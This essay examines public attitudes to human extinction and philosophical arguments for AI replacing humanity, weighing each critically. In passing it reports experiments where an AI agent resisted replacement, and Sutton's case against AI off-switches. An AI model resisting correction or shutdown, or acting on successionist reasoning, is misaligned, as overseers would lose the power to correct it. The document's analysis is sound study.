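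The comparison also can't show how strong the preference is, because choosing the longer future doesn't mean giving up any person-years. If that future lasted only 200,000 years, its total would fall to 200 billion person-years. People who treat duration as a tie-breaker would then switch to the shorter future, so anyone who still chose the longer one would prefer it strongly enough to give up a third of the person-years.

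Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up to test whether people prefer the longer future because knowing that humanity will continue gives them a greater sense of personal meaning. That would have come close to testing Scheffler's conjecture. No full paper on the duration preference seems to have appeared, so the finding rests on a single early study.

In their 2026 paper on lay beliefs, Coleman and colleagues found that participants' most strongly endorsed reasons for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering, which suggests they cared about more than how people died. This is weaker evidence that they wanted humanity itself to continue, because someone can regret the lost progress without minding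 whether humans are the ones who make it.

Both futures on the poster belonged to humans, so the preference for the longer one doesn't show whether participants think "humanity" has to be biological. Those who chose it because they wanted civilisation to last might be glad if AIs kept civilisation going for another million years, while those who chose it for the sake of human beings might think humanity had already ended by then.

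## The view that AI should succeed humanity

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for successionism in his book *Mind Children* (1988). More recent supporters include Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Google's Larry Page is apparently another.

They reason in different ways, but the strongest case has four steps:

1. What matters is that there are minds with good experiences or great achievements, whatever species they belong to.
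2. AIs could have far more of these than humans.
3. Humanity won't last in its present form whatever we do.
4. So it could be right to hand the future over to AIs.

Someone who thinks extinction is bad because of the happiness or discoveries it would prevent is already close to accepting the first step.

### Whether the species matters

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He told a symposium in New York that humanity might not be the best carrier and suggested that we should let AI take the flame if it could carry it much further, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

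A thought experiment in Moravec's book supports the same idea. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that behaves exactly like that layer. When the patient can't tell the difference, the program takes over and the surgeon removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Moravec thinks the patient survives, because a person is a pattern and not the material the pattern is made of. If he is right, a mind on a computer can matter as much as one in a brain.

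The story is most convincing for copies of human minds. An AI built from scratch doesn't continue anyone's pattern, so we would need some other reason to believe that it has a mind.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist can agree and point out that a conscious AI would be someone too, so its life would be valuable to it. Samuel's point is stronger as a defence of taking our own side. Someone loyal to humanity, as Williams thought we may be, could accept that AI minds matter as much as ours and still refuse to give up humanity's place.

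### Whether AIs could have more of what matters

Shapiro (2026), who used to believe that AI should succeed humanity, sets out the case for it in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which trees and insects can hardly change except by evolving, while humans can also learn and pass on what they learn. A machine could do all this and also redesign its own hardware. It could presumably copy itself and live where no human could survive, so there could be vastly more AI minds than human ones.

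The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the possibility in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that each AI might also matter more than each human. Most philosophers hold that nothing matters more than a human, and they agree that it is worse to kill a human than a dog or a frog. If humans matter more than frogs because their lives are so much richer, it is hard to see why a being with a much richer life than ours wouldn't matter more than we do. One answer is that all beings above some threshold matter equally. We don't think it is worse to kill people who are far cleverer or feel things more deeply than others. A successionist needn't settle this, because a very large number of AIs could outweigh us even if each mattered no more than one person.

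The case for succession depends on AIs being conscious, at least for people who think value lies in experience. A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness. Successionists can reply that they only want to hand over to conscious AIs, but then they need a way to tell which AIs are conscious. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe joy and grief whether or not it feels anything, so what it says about its feelings is weak evidence.

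Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, has a different worry, that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade policymakers to grant AIs moral standing, which would be used to excuse neglecting human needs. This is a reason to be careful about who decides whether to grant AIs moral standing and why, but it isn't evidence that AIs lack it. People could also grant AIs some standing without letting their interests override ours.

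### Whether humanity will last anyway

Sutton pointed out to David A. Price, whose essay on successionists appeared in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, that most species go extinct. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Sutton's remark that humans are "the most interesting part of the universe right now". Sutton added that this might not always be so.

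Even if humanity survives, people and their values will change. Samuel, who opposes successionism, agrees that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, uses the change in values to defend handing control to AIs that pursue what is objectively good. Critics fear that such AIs would create a world alien to human values, but the essay argues that human values will shift so dramatically over long periods that a future under human control could end up just as alien.

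*Why I am not a successionist* replies that it matters how the change happens. We evolved from earlier apes through an unbroken line of parents and children. It contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be admirable, but they wouldn't be the chimps' descendants, and the chimps would have had good reason to prefer a future with their own.

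The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because AIs learn from human language, science and art, while the llamas in the story get only their upkeep from the chimps. Moravec would say that AIs descend from us through culture instead of genes. Whether this makes up for having no biological descendants depends on why someone wants descendants. It might satisfy a teacher who hopes to pass on ideas, but probably not a grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren.

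The fact that humanity will change also doesn't give us a reason to replace it now, just as the fact that everybody dies eventually doesn't make it acceptable to end a life early. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, replacing it this century would take away most of that time.

### From the premises to a handover

Someone could accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, because it isn't clear why humans would have to disappear. A successionist might try to answer with an expected-value calculation.

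Suppose that a future with humans alone is worth 1, and that a future with AIs alone is worth k if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't. If the probability that they are conscious is q, and the handover harms nobody, the AI future has the higher expected value whenever qk is greater than 1. With a 10% chance of consciousness, a future with conscious AIs would need to be more than ten times as good as the human one. Bostrom's lower bound for a future that includes minds on computers is 10^36 times his figure for humans on Earth, so on his estimates even a one-in-a-billion chance that the AIs were conscious would be more than enough.

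But this compares AIs spread across space with humans confined to one planet. A third option is that AIs settle space and humans keep the Earth. The AIs' enormous future in space is then the same whether or not humans keep the Earth, so it cancels out. The remaining question is whether AIs would use one planet so much better than we do that it would be worth ending humanity to give it to them. Someone who only adds up happiness might still say yes, but the astronomical numbers would no longer support that answer.

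Forethought's essay suggests a deal of this kind, in which present human values govern our region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Torres calls this the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view, and argues that such an arrangement is unlikely to last because beings far more powerful than us would find us useless and in the way. Torres means this as a reason not to create such beings, though a successionist could use the same prediction to argue that we must choose between them and us. The prediction assumes that the new beings would care little about humans, but if they were as good as successionists hope, they might well leave us one planet.

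A handover would also be hard to reverse. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* points out that correcting an AI's wrong values might require something the AI opposed, which humans could do only if they were still in control. It mentions experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent resisted being replaced, even by a more capable model with the same goals. An AI like that, once in charge of the world, could block its own improvement. Forethought's essay offers a partial reply. It argues that the default future is likely to fall far short of what it could be, so a handover only needs to be better than that. That is true, but people who remain in control have at least some chance of noticing and correcting their mistakes.

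Sutton's main argument for giving up control is about fairness to the AIs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he argued that treating powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical. He told Price that parents wouldn't want a button to turn a child off if the child did the wrong thing. If AIs turn out to be persons, this is a powerful objection to keeping such a button. But it supports freedom for AIs and gives little reason for them to inherit everything. Freeing slaves doesn't require giving them our homes, and parents don't usually have to die out for their children to be independent.

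Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, drew a different lesson from the comparison. He thought we should treat AI the way good parents treat a child, whose whole career they don't plan but whom they try to raise to be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we could agree to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said parents manage to give their children a decent education without settling what true morality is.

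Sutton then said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. Humanity could in theory dwindle by choice, since people could each decide whether to have children. But a voluntary handover to AIs would be hard to achieve, because nobody could opt out of a world run by them, and if even a few million people refused to give up their share in running it, the handover would be imposed on them. Sutton's remark that most people have little influence over governments anyway doesn't resolve this, because people who lack a say can still object to losing any chance of one.

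### What a successor has to be like

Successionists disagree about which AIs would be fit to replace us. Moravec mainly required that they come from us. He called future machines our "mind children" because we would build them and they would carry on our culture. He expected them to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humans quietly faded away. He didn't require proof that they would be happier or morally better than us.

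In his interview with Patel, Sutton says AIs are special because people design them. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which stars, planets, life and finally designed beings appear. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed beings can understand and change themselves, and can design others. One difficulty with this distinction is that engineers produce today's AI by training it on large amounts of data and poorly understand what goes on inside, so in this respect it is more like a child than a bridge.

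Sutton thinks it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring, and that we could choose to be proud of them instead of horrified. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton did suggest a further condition to Price, saying he thought it would be OK for humans to go if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

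Page seems to set fewer conditions on AI successors. Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* that, during an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This secondhand account doesn't establish whether Page would accept every form of digital life.

Faggella is more selective and wants to build a "worthy successor". In *Richard Ngo*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he describes the series as a search for the kinds of posthuman intelligence that deserve to steer the future. His criteria include consciousness and the expansion of what he calls "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively takes to mean the spark of life. In a conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026), Faggella also discussed forms of succession that we should avoid.

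Guests on Faggella's podcast have proposed successors of their own. According to the title of the episode *Martin Rees* (2025), the British cosmologist thinks we should step aside if the AIs are conscious. In *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Humans could presumably belong to such a civilisation, so it would not have to replace them.

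Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, sets the fewest conditions on what a successor should be like. The movement wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote about it under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to extract more of that energy. They see life and intelligence as results of this process, and think we should help it along. Verdon says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he doesn't mind whether the intelligence runs on cells or on chips.

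Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that we should help. Iron tends to rust, and nobody thinks we have a duty to help it rust. Verdon could say that intelligence is worth promoting and rust is not, but then his argument would rest on the value of intelligence, and the thermodynamics would add nothing. An unconscious AI that covered the galaxy in power stations would seem to be a great success by e/acc's standard, but by Rees's standard humanity would have had no reason to step aside for it.

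Few successionists say openly that AI successors may kill us. Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's AI company xAI, came close. According to Torres, he argued on X that we should build a worthy successor, and that if it took humanity apart to build data centres from our atoms, we should accept that. Musk quickly fired him.

### Inevitable, permissible or desirable

Someone who says that AI will succeed humanity might be making a prediction or a moral judgement. Sutton's best-known argument is a prediction. He told Patel that succession, either to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI, will happen for four reasons:

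- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree to restrict one dangerous thing without agreeing about much else. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable and harder to replace than those chemicals, so the precedent may not apply. Still, the lack of a world government doesn't by itself make succession inevitable.

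People who think succession would be terrible can make much the same forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI plotting to seize it. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more jobs, that need disappears. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy or listen to them, and companies that keep their human staff lose out to companies that replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of control an existential catastrophe and look for ways to prevent it.

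In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. This recommendation doesn't follow from the prediction. If succession were inevitable, it would be pointless to resist, but it could still be a tragedy. A patient with an incurable illness may have good reason to face death bravely without having any reason to be glad of it. Sutton also talks of better and worse outcomes, which accepts that we can still influence what kind of successors we get. If we can, calling succession inevitable may discourage people from trying.

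Saying that replacement would be permissible, or not wrong, is a weaker claim than saying we should aim for it. Sutton made the weaker claim when he told Price that replacement would be "OK" under certain conditions. Page called it "desirable". According to Shapiro, Faggella goes further still and holds that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Successionists could therefore disagree about whether it would be wrong for a government to ban superintelligence or merely unnecessary.

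Which claim someone is making can be unclear. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't write that humans should disappear, but the metaphor seems to imply that we have no purpose after the handover. The writer Ginevra Lily Davis uses the same image more plainly in her essay "The Silicon Man", where she calls humans an intermediary step.

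*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the idea that humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. He isn't a successionist, because he believes human control will end but doesn't welcome it.

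*Why I am not a successionist* also makes an exception for emergencies. If extinction were nearly certain, its author would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, much as Lavazza and Vilaça would. But the author rejects choosing AI successors when human descendants could have the future instead.

### How common the view is in the AI field

The symposium where Faggella spoke took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. Samuel could attend only if she agreed to quote no one by name except the keynote speakers. One keynote speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella congratulated him on his courage and said this was probably the only room in the country where most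 people disagreed with him.

Afterwards, a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist there hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with no humans surviving, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. Some guests did not call themselves successionists, and some wanted to keep an enhanced version of humanity.

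Samuel concludes that this view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Her article is good evidence that some people at leading AI companies hold it, but it can't show how many do. Faggella's guests were invited to an event on worthy successors, and some may have come out of curiosity. The views of one employee at a company with thousands of staff are also weak evidence of what his colleagues think.

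No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would accept or welcome replacement by AI. Researchers have estimated in surveys how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but those estimates don't show whether they would mind. The only evidence of how common the view is comes from the impressions of a few people who know the field. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that the number of people who hold it is "small" but that they are in very influential positions. Shapiro also describes the group as small, but says it is growing. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, has overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it, but she doesn't think many people believe this.

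*Why I am not a successionist* gives a much higher estimate, that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced AI with the right values. This may not contradict Lanier, because many people might accept replacement by a hypothetical AI that was wise, kind and shared their values, while very few want to hand the world to any AI that companies are likely to build. The estimates may also be too low, because people who think their view is taboo have reason to hide it.

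The number of believers may matter less than which jobs they hold. Very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs can affect decisions for the whole of civilisation, according to an interview summarised by Qureshi. Sutton has high standing among researchers but doesn't run one of the large AI companies. Musk does, but it is unclear whether he wants AI to replace humanity or merely expects it.

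## How people judge extinction against near-extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would not find extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested this on members of the British and American public, students at the University of Oxford, and people devoted to preventing extinction. Most members of the public answered as Parfit predicted. Far more found extinction uniquely bad in groups that the researchers had reminded of humanity's future or told that this future would be splendid.

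### Whether people call extinction bad at all

The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. On a scale from 1 (definitely not bad) to 7 (definitely bad), the average answer was 5.6. Participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.0 out of 7) and that they had a moral obligation to help (5.7). They also rated funding to prevent extinction as more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 is the midpoint), though the researchers didn't ask them to accept cuts in those areas.

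The 78% figure partly reflects the answer options, which were only "bad" and "not bad". When Coleman and colleagues added "neither good nor bad", between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese respondents called extinction bad. The surveys also sampled different people in different years, so the answer options may not explain the whole gap.

The survey of 183 Americans suggests that some people object to the loss of the future as well as to the deaths. Participants rated how good the future would be if humanity survived, and those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse. The correlation was 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which is high for this kind of research. If everyone held a strict equivalence view, there should be no correlation, because on that view the quality of the future doesn't affect how bad extinction is.

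Alternatively, someone who is gloomy or thinks badly of human beings may expect a poor future and also not mind much if humanity ends, without one belief leading to the other. Consistent with this, people who described themselves as generally optimistic tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.32).

The average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, or very slightly better. Schubert said in his 2018 talk that people in a preliminary study had expected it to be slightly worse. Neither group, on average, expected the kind of future that makes Bostrom think extinction would be so terrible.

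### Five versions of the question

The main study had 1,251 British participants, and the researchers repeated it with 855 Americans. They assigned each participant at random to one of five versions of the three outcomes. The control version was the standard one, with no catastrophe (A), 80% of people killed (B) or everyone killed (C). The other four were:

- **Animals.** The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
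- **Sterilisation.** The catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- **Salience.** The outcomes are the same as in the control version, but a note asks participants to remember the long-term consequences. It explains that humanity could recover from B and go on to a long future, whereas after C there is no future.
- **Utopia.** In A and B, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness, although in B it first has to recover its numbers. In C, no human will ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture is lost.

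The table shows the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they picked the gap between B and C. It includes only participants who ranked A best and C worst. The last two groups saw only the control and utopia versions.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
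| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was therefore right about the public, at least when people aren't prompted. The British and American results are similar, except in the sterilisation version.

The people in the last column work on or care about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They kept the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause, then dropped 12 who failed an attention check, leaving 71. Most of this group found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, and the promise of a utopia made no significant difference.

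Schubert and colleagues take this link between people's answers and what they do with their lives as a sign that their question measures something real. They also suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people take up this cause. But taking up the cause could just as well lead people to find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit's thought experiment is well known among effective altruists, and many of these participants had probably read it and knew his answer.

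### Less harm to individuals

The animal and sterilisation versions are meant to reduce the harm to individuals without changing the loss of the species. If people pick the gap between A and B because they feel strongly for the victims, fewer should pick it when the victims matter less to them or don't die.

The researchers chose zebras because losing the species would hardly affect human lives, unlike losing pigs or dogs. They reasoned that people feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human, but may still care about zebras as a species.

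If people simply weigh the deaths against the lost future, their answers depend only on the ratio between the two. Caring about everything to do with zebras a hundredth as much as about the human equivalent wouldn't change that ratio, so it wouldn't change the answers. The rise from 23% for humans to 44% for zebras in Britain therefore means that people give the survival of the species more weight, relative to individual deaths, for zebras than for humans.

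It doesn't follow that people care much about the survival of the human species. Conservation charities have taught us to think of wild animals as species that may be saved or lost, and few people mourn a particular zebra. People may also find it easier to believe that zebras could recover, because they know of other animals that breeding programmes have saved from extinction.

The sterilisation version is more relevant because it concerns human beings. More people found extinction uniquely bad here too, but the result is harder to interpret. Even someone who holds the equivalence view might pick the gap between B and C because the last generation would have a lonely old age.

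The result was also much weaker in the United States. The American share was 29%, against 19% in the control group. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The British share was 47%, and the difference between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is unclear. The British sample had a smaller share of women (35%, against 49%), and the two samples may have come from different websites, but there is no evidence in the study that either affected the result.

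In the two countries combined, 39% found extinction uniquely bad in the sterilisation version, compared with 22% in the control version. So the killing probably explains part of the usual answer, but most people still picked the gap between A and B even with the killing removed.

### A reminder and a promise

The salience version tests whether people overlook the future. According to Schubert, it only points out what participants could have worked out for themselves. The share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries.

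One reason to be careful about this result is that the note says humanity could recover after 80% of people die. For participants who had assumed that such a catastrophe would end civilisation, the note may have changed their minds about recovery as well as drawing their attention to the future.

Participants may also take the note as a hint about the answer the researchers want. It asks them to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, and puts those last three words in bold. A cooperative participant might conclude that a good answer gives those consequences a lot of weight. No version asked participants to remember the victims. When an audience member at Schubert's talk asked about a version that stressed suffering, Schubert said the team had not considered one. A version with both reminders would be a fairer test. If about half of participants still found extinction uniquely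 bad, the hint would be very unlikely to explain that result.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changes many things at once:

- The future is very long.
- It is better than the present in every way.
- Humanity is certain to recover from B.
- The text spells out what is lost in C, including all knowledge and culture.

The layout may matter too, because A and B end with the same two cheerful sentences and look alike on the page, while C is short and bleak. Schubert told his audience that this was "a very strong manipulation" and that a weaker version might not have persuaded as many people. The experiment can't separate the effects of the future's length, its quality and the certainty of recovery.

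Hints probably don't fully explain the results. The salience version explicitly tells participants what to consider and the utopia version doesn't, yet the utopia version scored 27 percentage points higher in both countries. If participants were only following instructions, the salience version should have had the larger effect.

The smaller catastrophe in the study killed 80% of people, which makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad than Parfit's 99% does. Torres cites the study as showing how most people answer Parfit's original question. That inference is safe for the control version, but we can't safely assume that 77% would still find extinction uniquely bad in a utopia version where the smaller catastrophe killed 99%.

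### People who ranked the outcomes another way

In the British control group, 44 of 257 people did not give the expected ranking, and neither did 34 of the 99 Oxford students. The percentages above exclude these participants.

Some of them may have misread the instructions. Schubert said in his talk that online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand, and he wouldn't read too much into these. But others may have meant their answers, because they expected the survivors of B to be miserable or thought the world would be better off without us. People with either view don't find extinction uniquely bad, so it would be reasonable to count them with the others who don't.

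The table shows how much this could matter in the control version. The third column shows the result if none of the people left out found extinction uniquely bad, and the last column shows the result if all of them did, which is much less likely.

| Sample | Found extinction uniquely bad, of those who gave the expected ranking | Share of everyone, if nobody left out did | Share of everyone, if everybody left out did |
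|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| American public | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| Oxford students | 37% | 24% | 59% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | 77% | 87% |

Parfit's prediction holds for the British and American samples under any assumption. It is less certain for the students, although the last column is an extreme case.

The students also look less unusual when we count everyone. On that basis, 24% of them and 19% of the British public found extinction uniquely bad, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The published figures are 37% and 23%, which might suggest that education makes people more concerned about the future, but they leave out people who gave another ranking.

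In the utopia version, 15% of the students gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 34% in the control version. Since carelessness should be about equally common in both groups, many of the control students who gave an unexpected ranking probably did think that extinction was no worse than near-extinction, or that it was better than no catastrophe. The utopia text removes the most obvious reasons for these views, because the survivors' descendants end up happy and people stop fighting one another.

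Including everyone also lowers the share of people in the salience version who found extinction uniquely bad, from 50% to 39% in Britain and from 39% to 33% in the United States. The lower figures are still about twice those in the control version.

### Why most people pick the first gap

Schubert and colleagues think people focus by default on the immediate harm, most of which lies in the gap between A and B. They argue that the answers do not necessarily reflect people's considered views, because people often fail to think about the long term.

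Warren (2019) puts it more strongly in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an article for the British Psychological Society, and blames our reliance on gut feelings. This assumes that people who pick the first gap are mistaken. Someone who holds the equivalence view would say that they are right, and that the reminder led others to the wrong answer.

Mistakes are easier to show when participants are given a goal. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) had participants divide an imaginary 100 million dollars among three threats to humanity, so as to make it as likely as possible that we survive all of them. For that goal, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Suppose there are only two threats, and we have a 4% chance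 of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives us a 3.6% chance of surviving both threats rather than 3.2%. Schubert and colleagues gave their participants no such goal, and philosophers disagree about the right answer to their question.

The utopia version is the best evidence against the rival reading that most people hold the equivalence view. Someone who holds that view should still pick the gap between A and B in the utopia version, because nobody is harmed by missing a paradise they would never have been born into. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, only 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans picked that gap. Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so the control group would presumably have answered in much the same way if they had read about the utopia. Unless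 the text led people to give answers they didn't believe, most of those who picked the gap between A and B in the control version can't have strictly held the equivalence view.

Other research also counts against this reading. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Narveson and others who defend the equivalence view deny that creating happy people is good. But when Schubert and colleagues asked their 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, just above the midpoint. People may think an extra happy life is good but not very important.

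But the failure of the equivalence reading doesn't mean that neglect of the future explains everything. The British results divide people roughly into quarters, if we assume that the prompts never made anyone less likely to find extinction uniquely bad:

- About a quarter find extinction uniquely bad without help.
- Another quarter do so once somebody reminds them of the future.
- Another quarter also need to hear that the future will be wonderful and that recovery is certain.
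- The last quarter pick the first gap whatever the text says.

Among Americans, the four groups' shares are about 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%. Neglect of the future can explain the second group but not the third, because the salience version pointed out the future to people like them, and those people still picked the first gap. They may have doubted that humanity would recover, expected a future no better than the present, or thought that future people matter, but less than the living.

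Some of them may also care about how well people live on average, not only about total happiness. Caviola et al. found that participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. They even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Someone who cares only about the average has strong reason to regret losing a utopia, but little reason to regret losing a future that is only as good as the present, however long it would last.

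Some hurried participants may have simply subtracted the numbers in the question. They had to say which difference was greater, between 0 and 80 or between 80 and 100, and 80 is more than 20. This can't explain most of the findings, because the zebra and sterilisation versions contain the same numbers and produced different results.

Schubert told his audience, many of whom wanted to reduce existential risk, that it was good news if people were merely pessimistic about the future, because information might make them less so. A deep moral conviction that extinction isn't especially important would be harder to change. The results suggest that this conviction is uncommon, though the people who picked the first gap even in the utopia version may well hold it.

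Schubert and colleagues also suggest that the public's answers could partly explain why the world spends so little on preventing extinction. This seems doubtful, since their American participants already wanted governments to give prevention more weight than other areas of spending. People can want extinction prevented without thinking it is uniquely bad.

### Quick answers and reflection

The researchers also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

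In both Britain and the United States, people who did better on this test were modestly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In the American sample, each step up in score multiplied the odds by about 1.2, which would raise a 30% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad to about 34%. The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.6 for Britain, but the coefficient beside it implies about 1.16, so the true figure is probably close to the American one.

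Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad, while intuition leads them to the opposite answer, but they say this needs more research. People who do well on reflection puzzles also tend to be better with numbers and more educated, and either could explain their answers. The published analysis combines all five versions of the question, so it doesn't show whether reflective people think of the future unprompted or just respond more readily to a prompt.

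To test the effect of reflection, researchers would have to prompt some people to reflect and not others. Caviola et al. did something like this in their work on populations, and found that participants who were prompted to reflect had a stronger preference for the population with the greater total welfare. If reflection had the same effect on judgements about extinction, it would favour Parfit's view, because a long future contains an enormous total of welfare. But it might not have the same effect, because the participants were comparing populations and the comparison didn't involve anyone dying.

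### Replications and later studies

The American and Oxford studies replicated the British one, and the paper mentions five supplementary studies that supported the findings. Together they make it unlikely that the main result was a fluke or a peculiarity of one sample. But a replication with the same wording will repeat any mistake in the wording, such as a hint to participants in the salience text, if there is one.

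Coleman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up. They asked participants how bad extinction would be, but not how it compared with near-extinction, and they say that comparing extinction with smaller catastrophes would be a valuable next step. When asked what they had imagined, most participants said they had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. If people imagine extinction this way even when no catastrophe is mentioned, it is not surprising that they focus mainly on the victims when one is.

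Schubert and colleagues gave the people devoted to reducing existential risk a different comparison, asking whether they would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, after which humanity recovers and lives on for a very long time. This question could be useful for the public, because people would have to weigh a great deal of suffering against the loss of the future, but it would need one change. "Painless" could mean that everybody dies in their sleep, and someone who cares only about harm to existing people might then choose to prevent extinction because it cuts short twice as many lives. If the question said instead that people gradually and willingly stopped having children, such a person should choose to prevent the catastrophe, and anyone who chose to prevent the extinction would have to be concerned about something other than harm to existing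 people.

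## How high people rank preventing extinction, and who would welcome it

Most people want extinction prevented, even though few find it uniquely bad. Coleman and colleagues ran five studies, with 2,147 participants, on how high a priority people think prevention should be. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be about 30% for prevention to become society's highest priority.

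| Study | Date | Participants | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | July 2022 | 185 Americans | Say whether extinction would be good or bad, how likely it is, and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority |
| 1b | February 2023 | 143 Chinese | Answer the same three questions in Mandarin |
| 2 | March 2024 | 251 Americans | Rate how bad extinction would be, rank its prevention among eight issues, and say who could reduce the risk |
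| 3 | January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Weigh prevention against other issues, in one group after considering a threat to a single city |
| 4 | March 2023 | 568 Americans | Weigh prevention against other issues, in one group after a short course on expected value |

### On its own and in a list

In Study 1a, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%, roughly the share it spends on health care.

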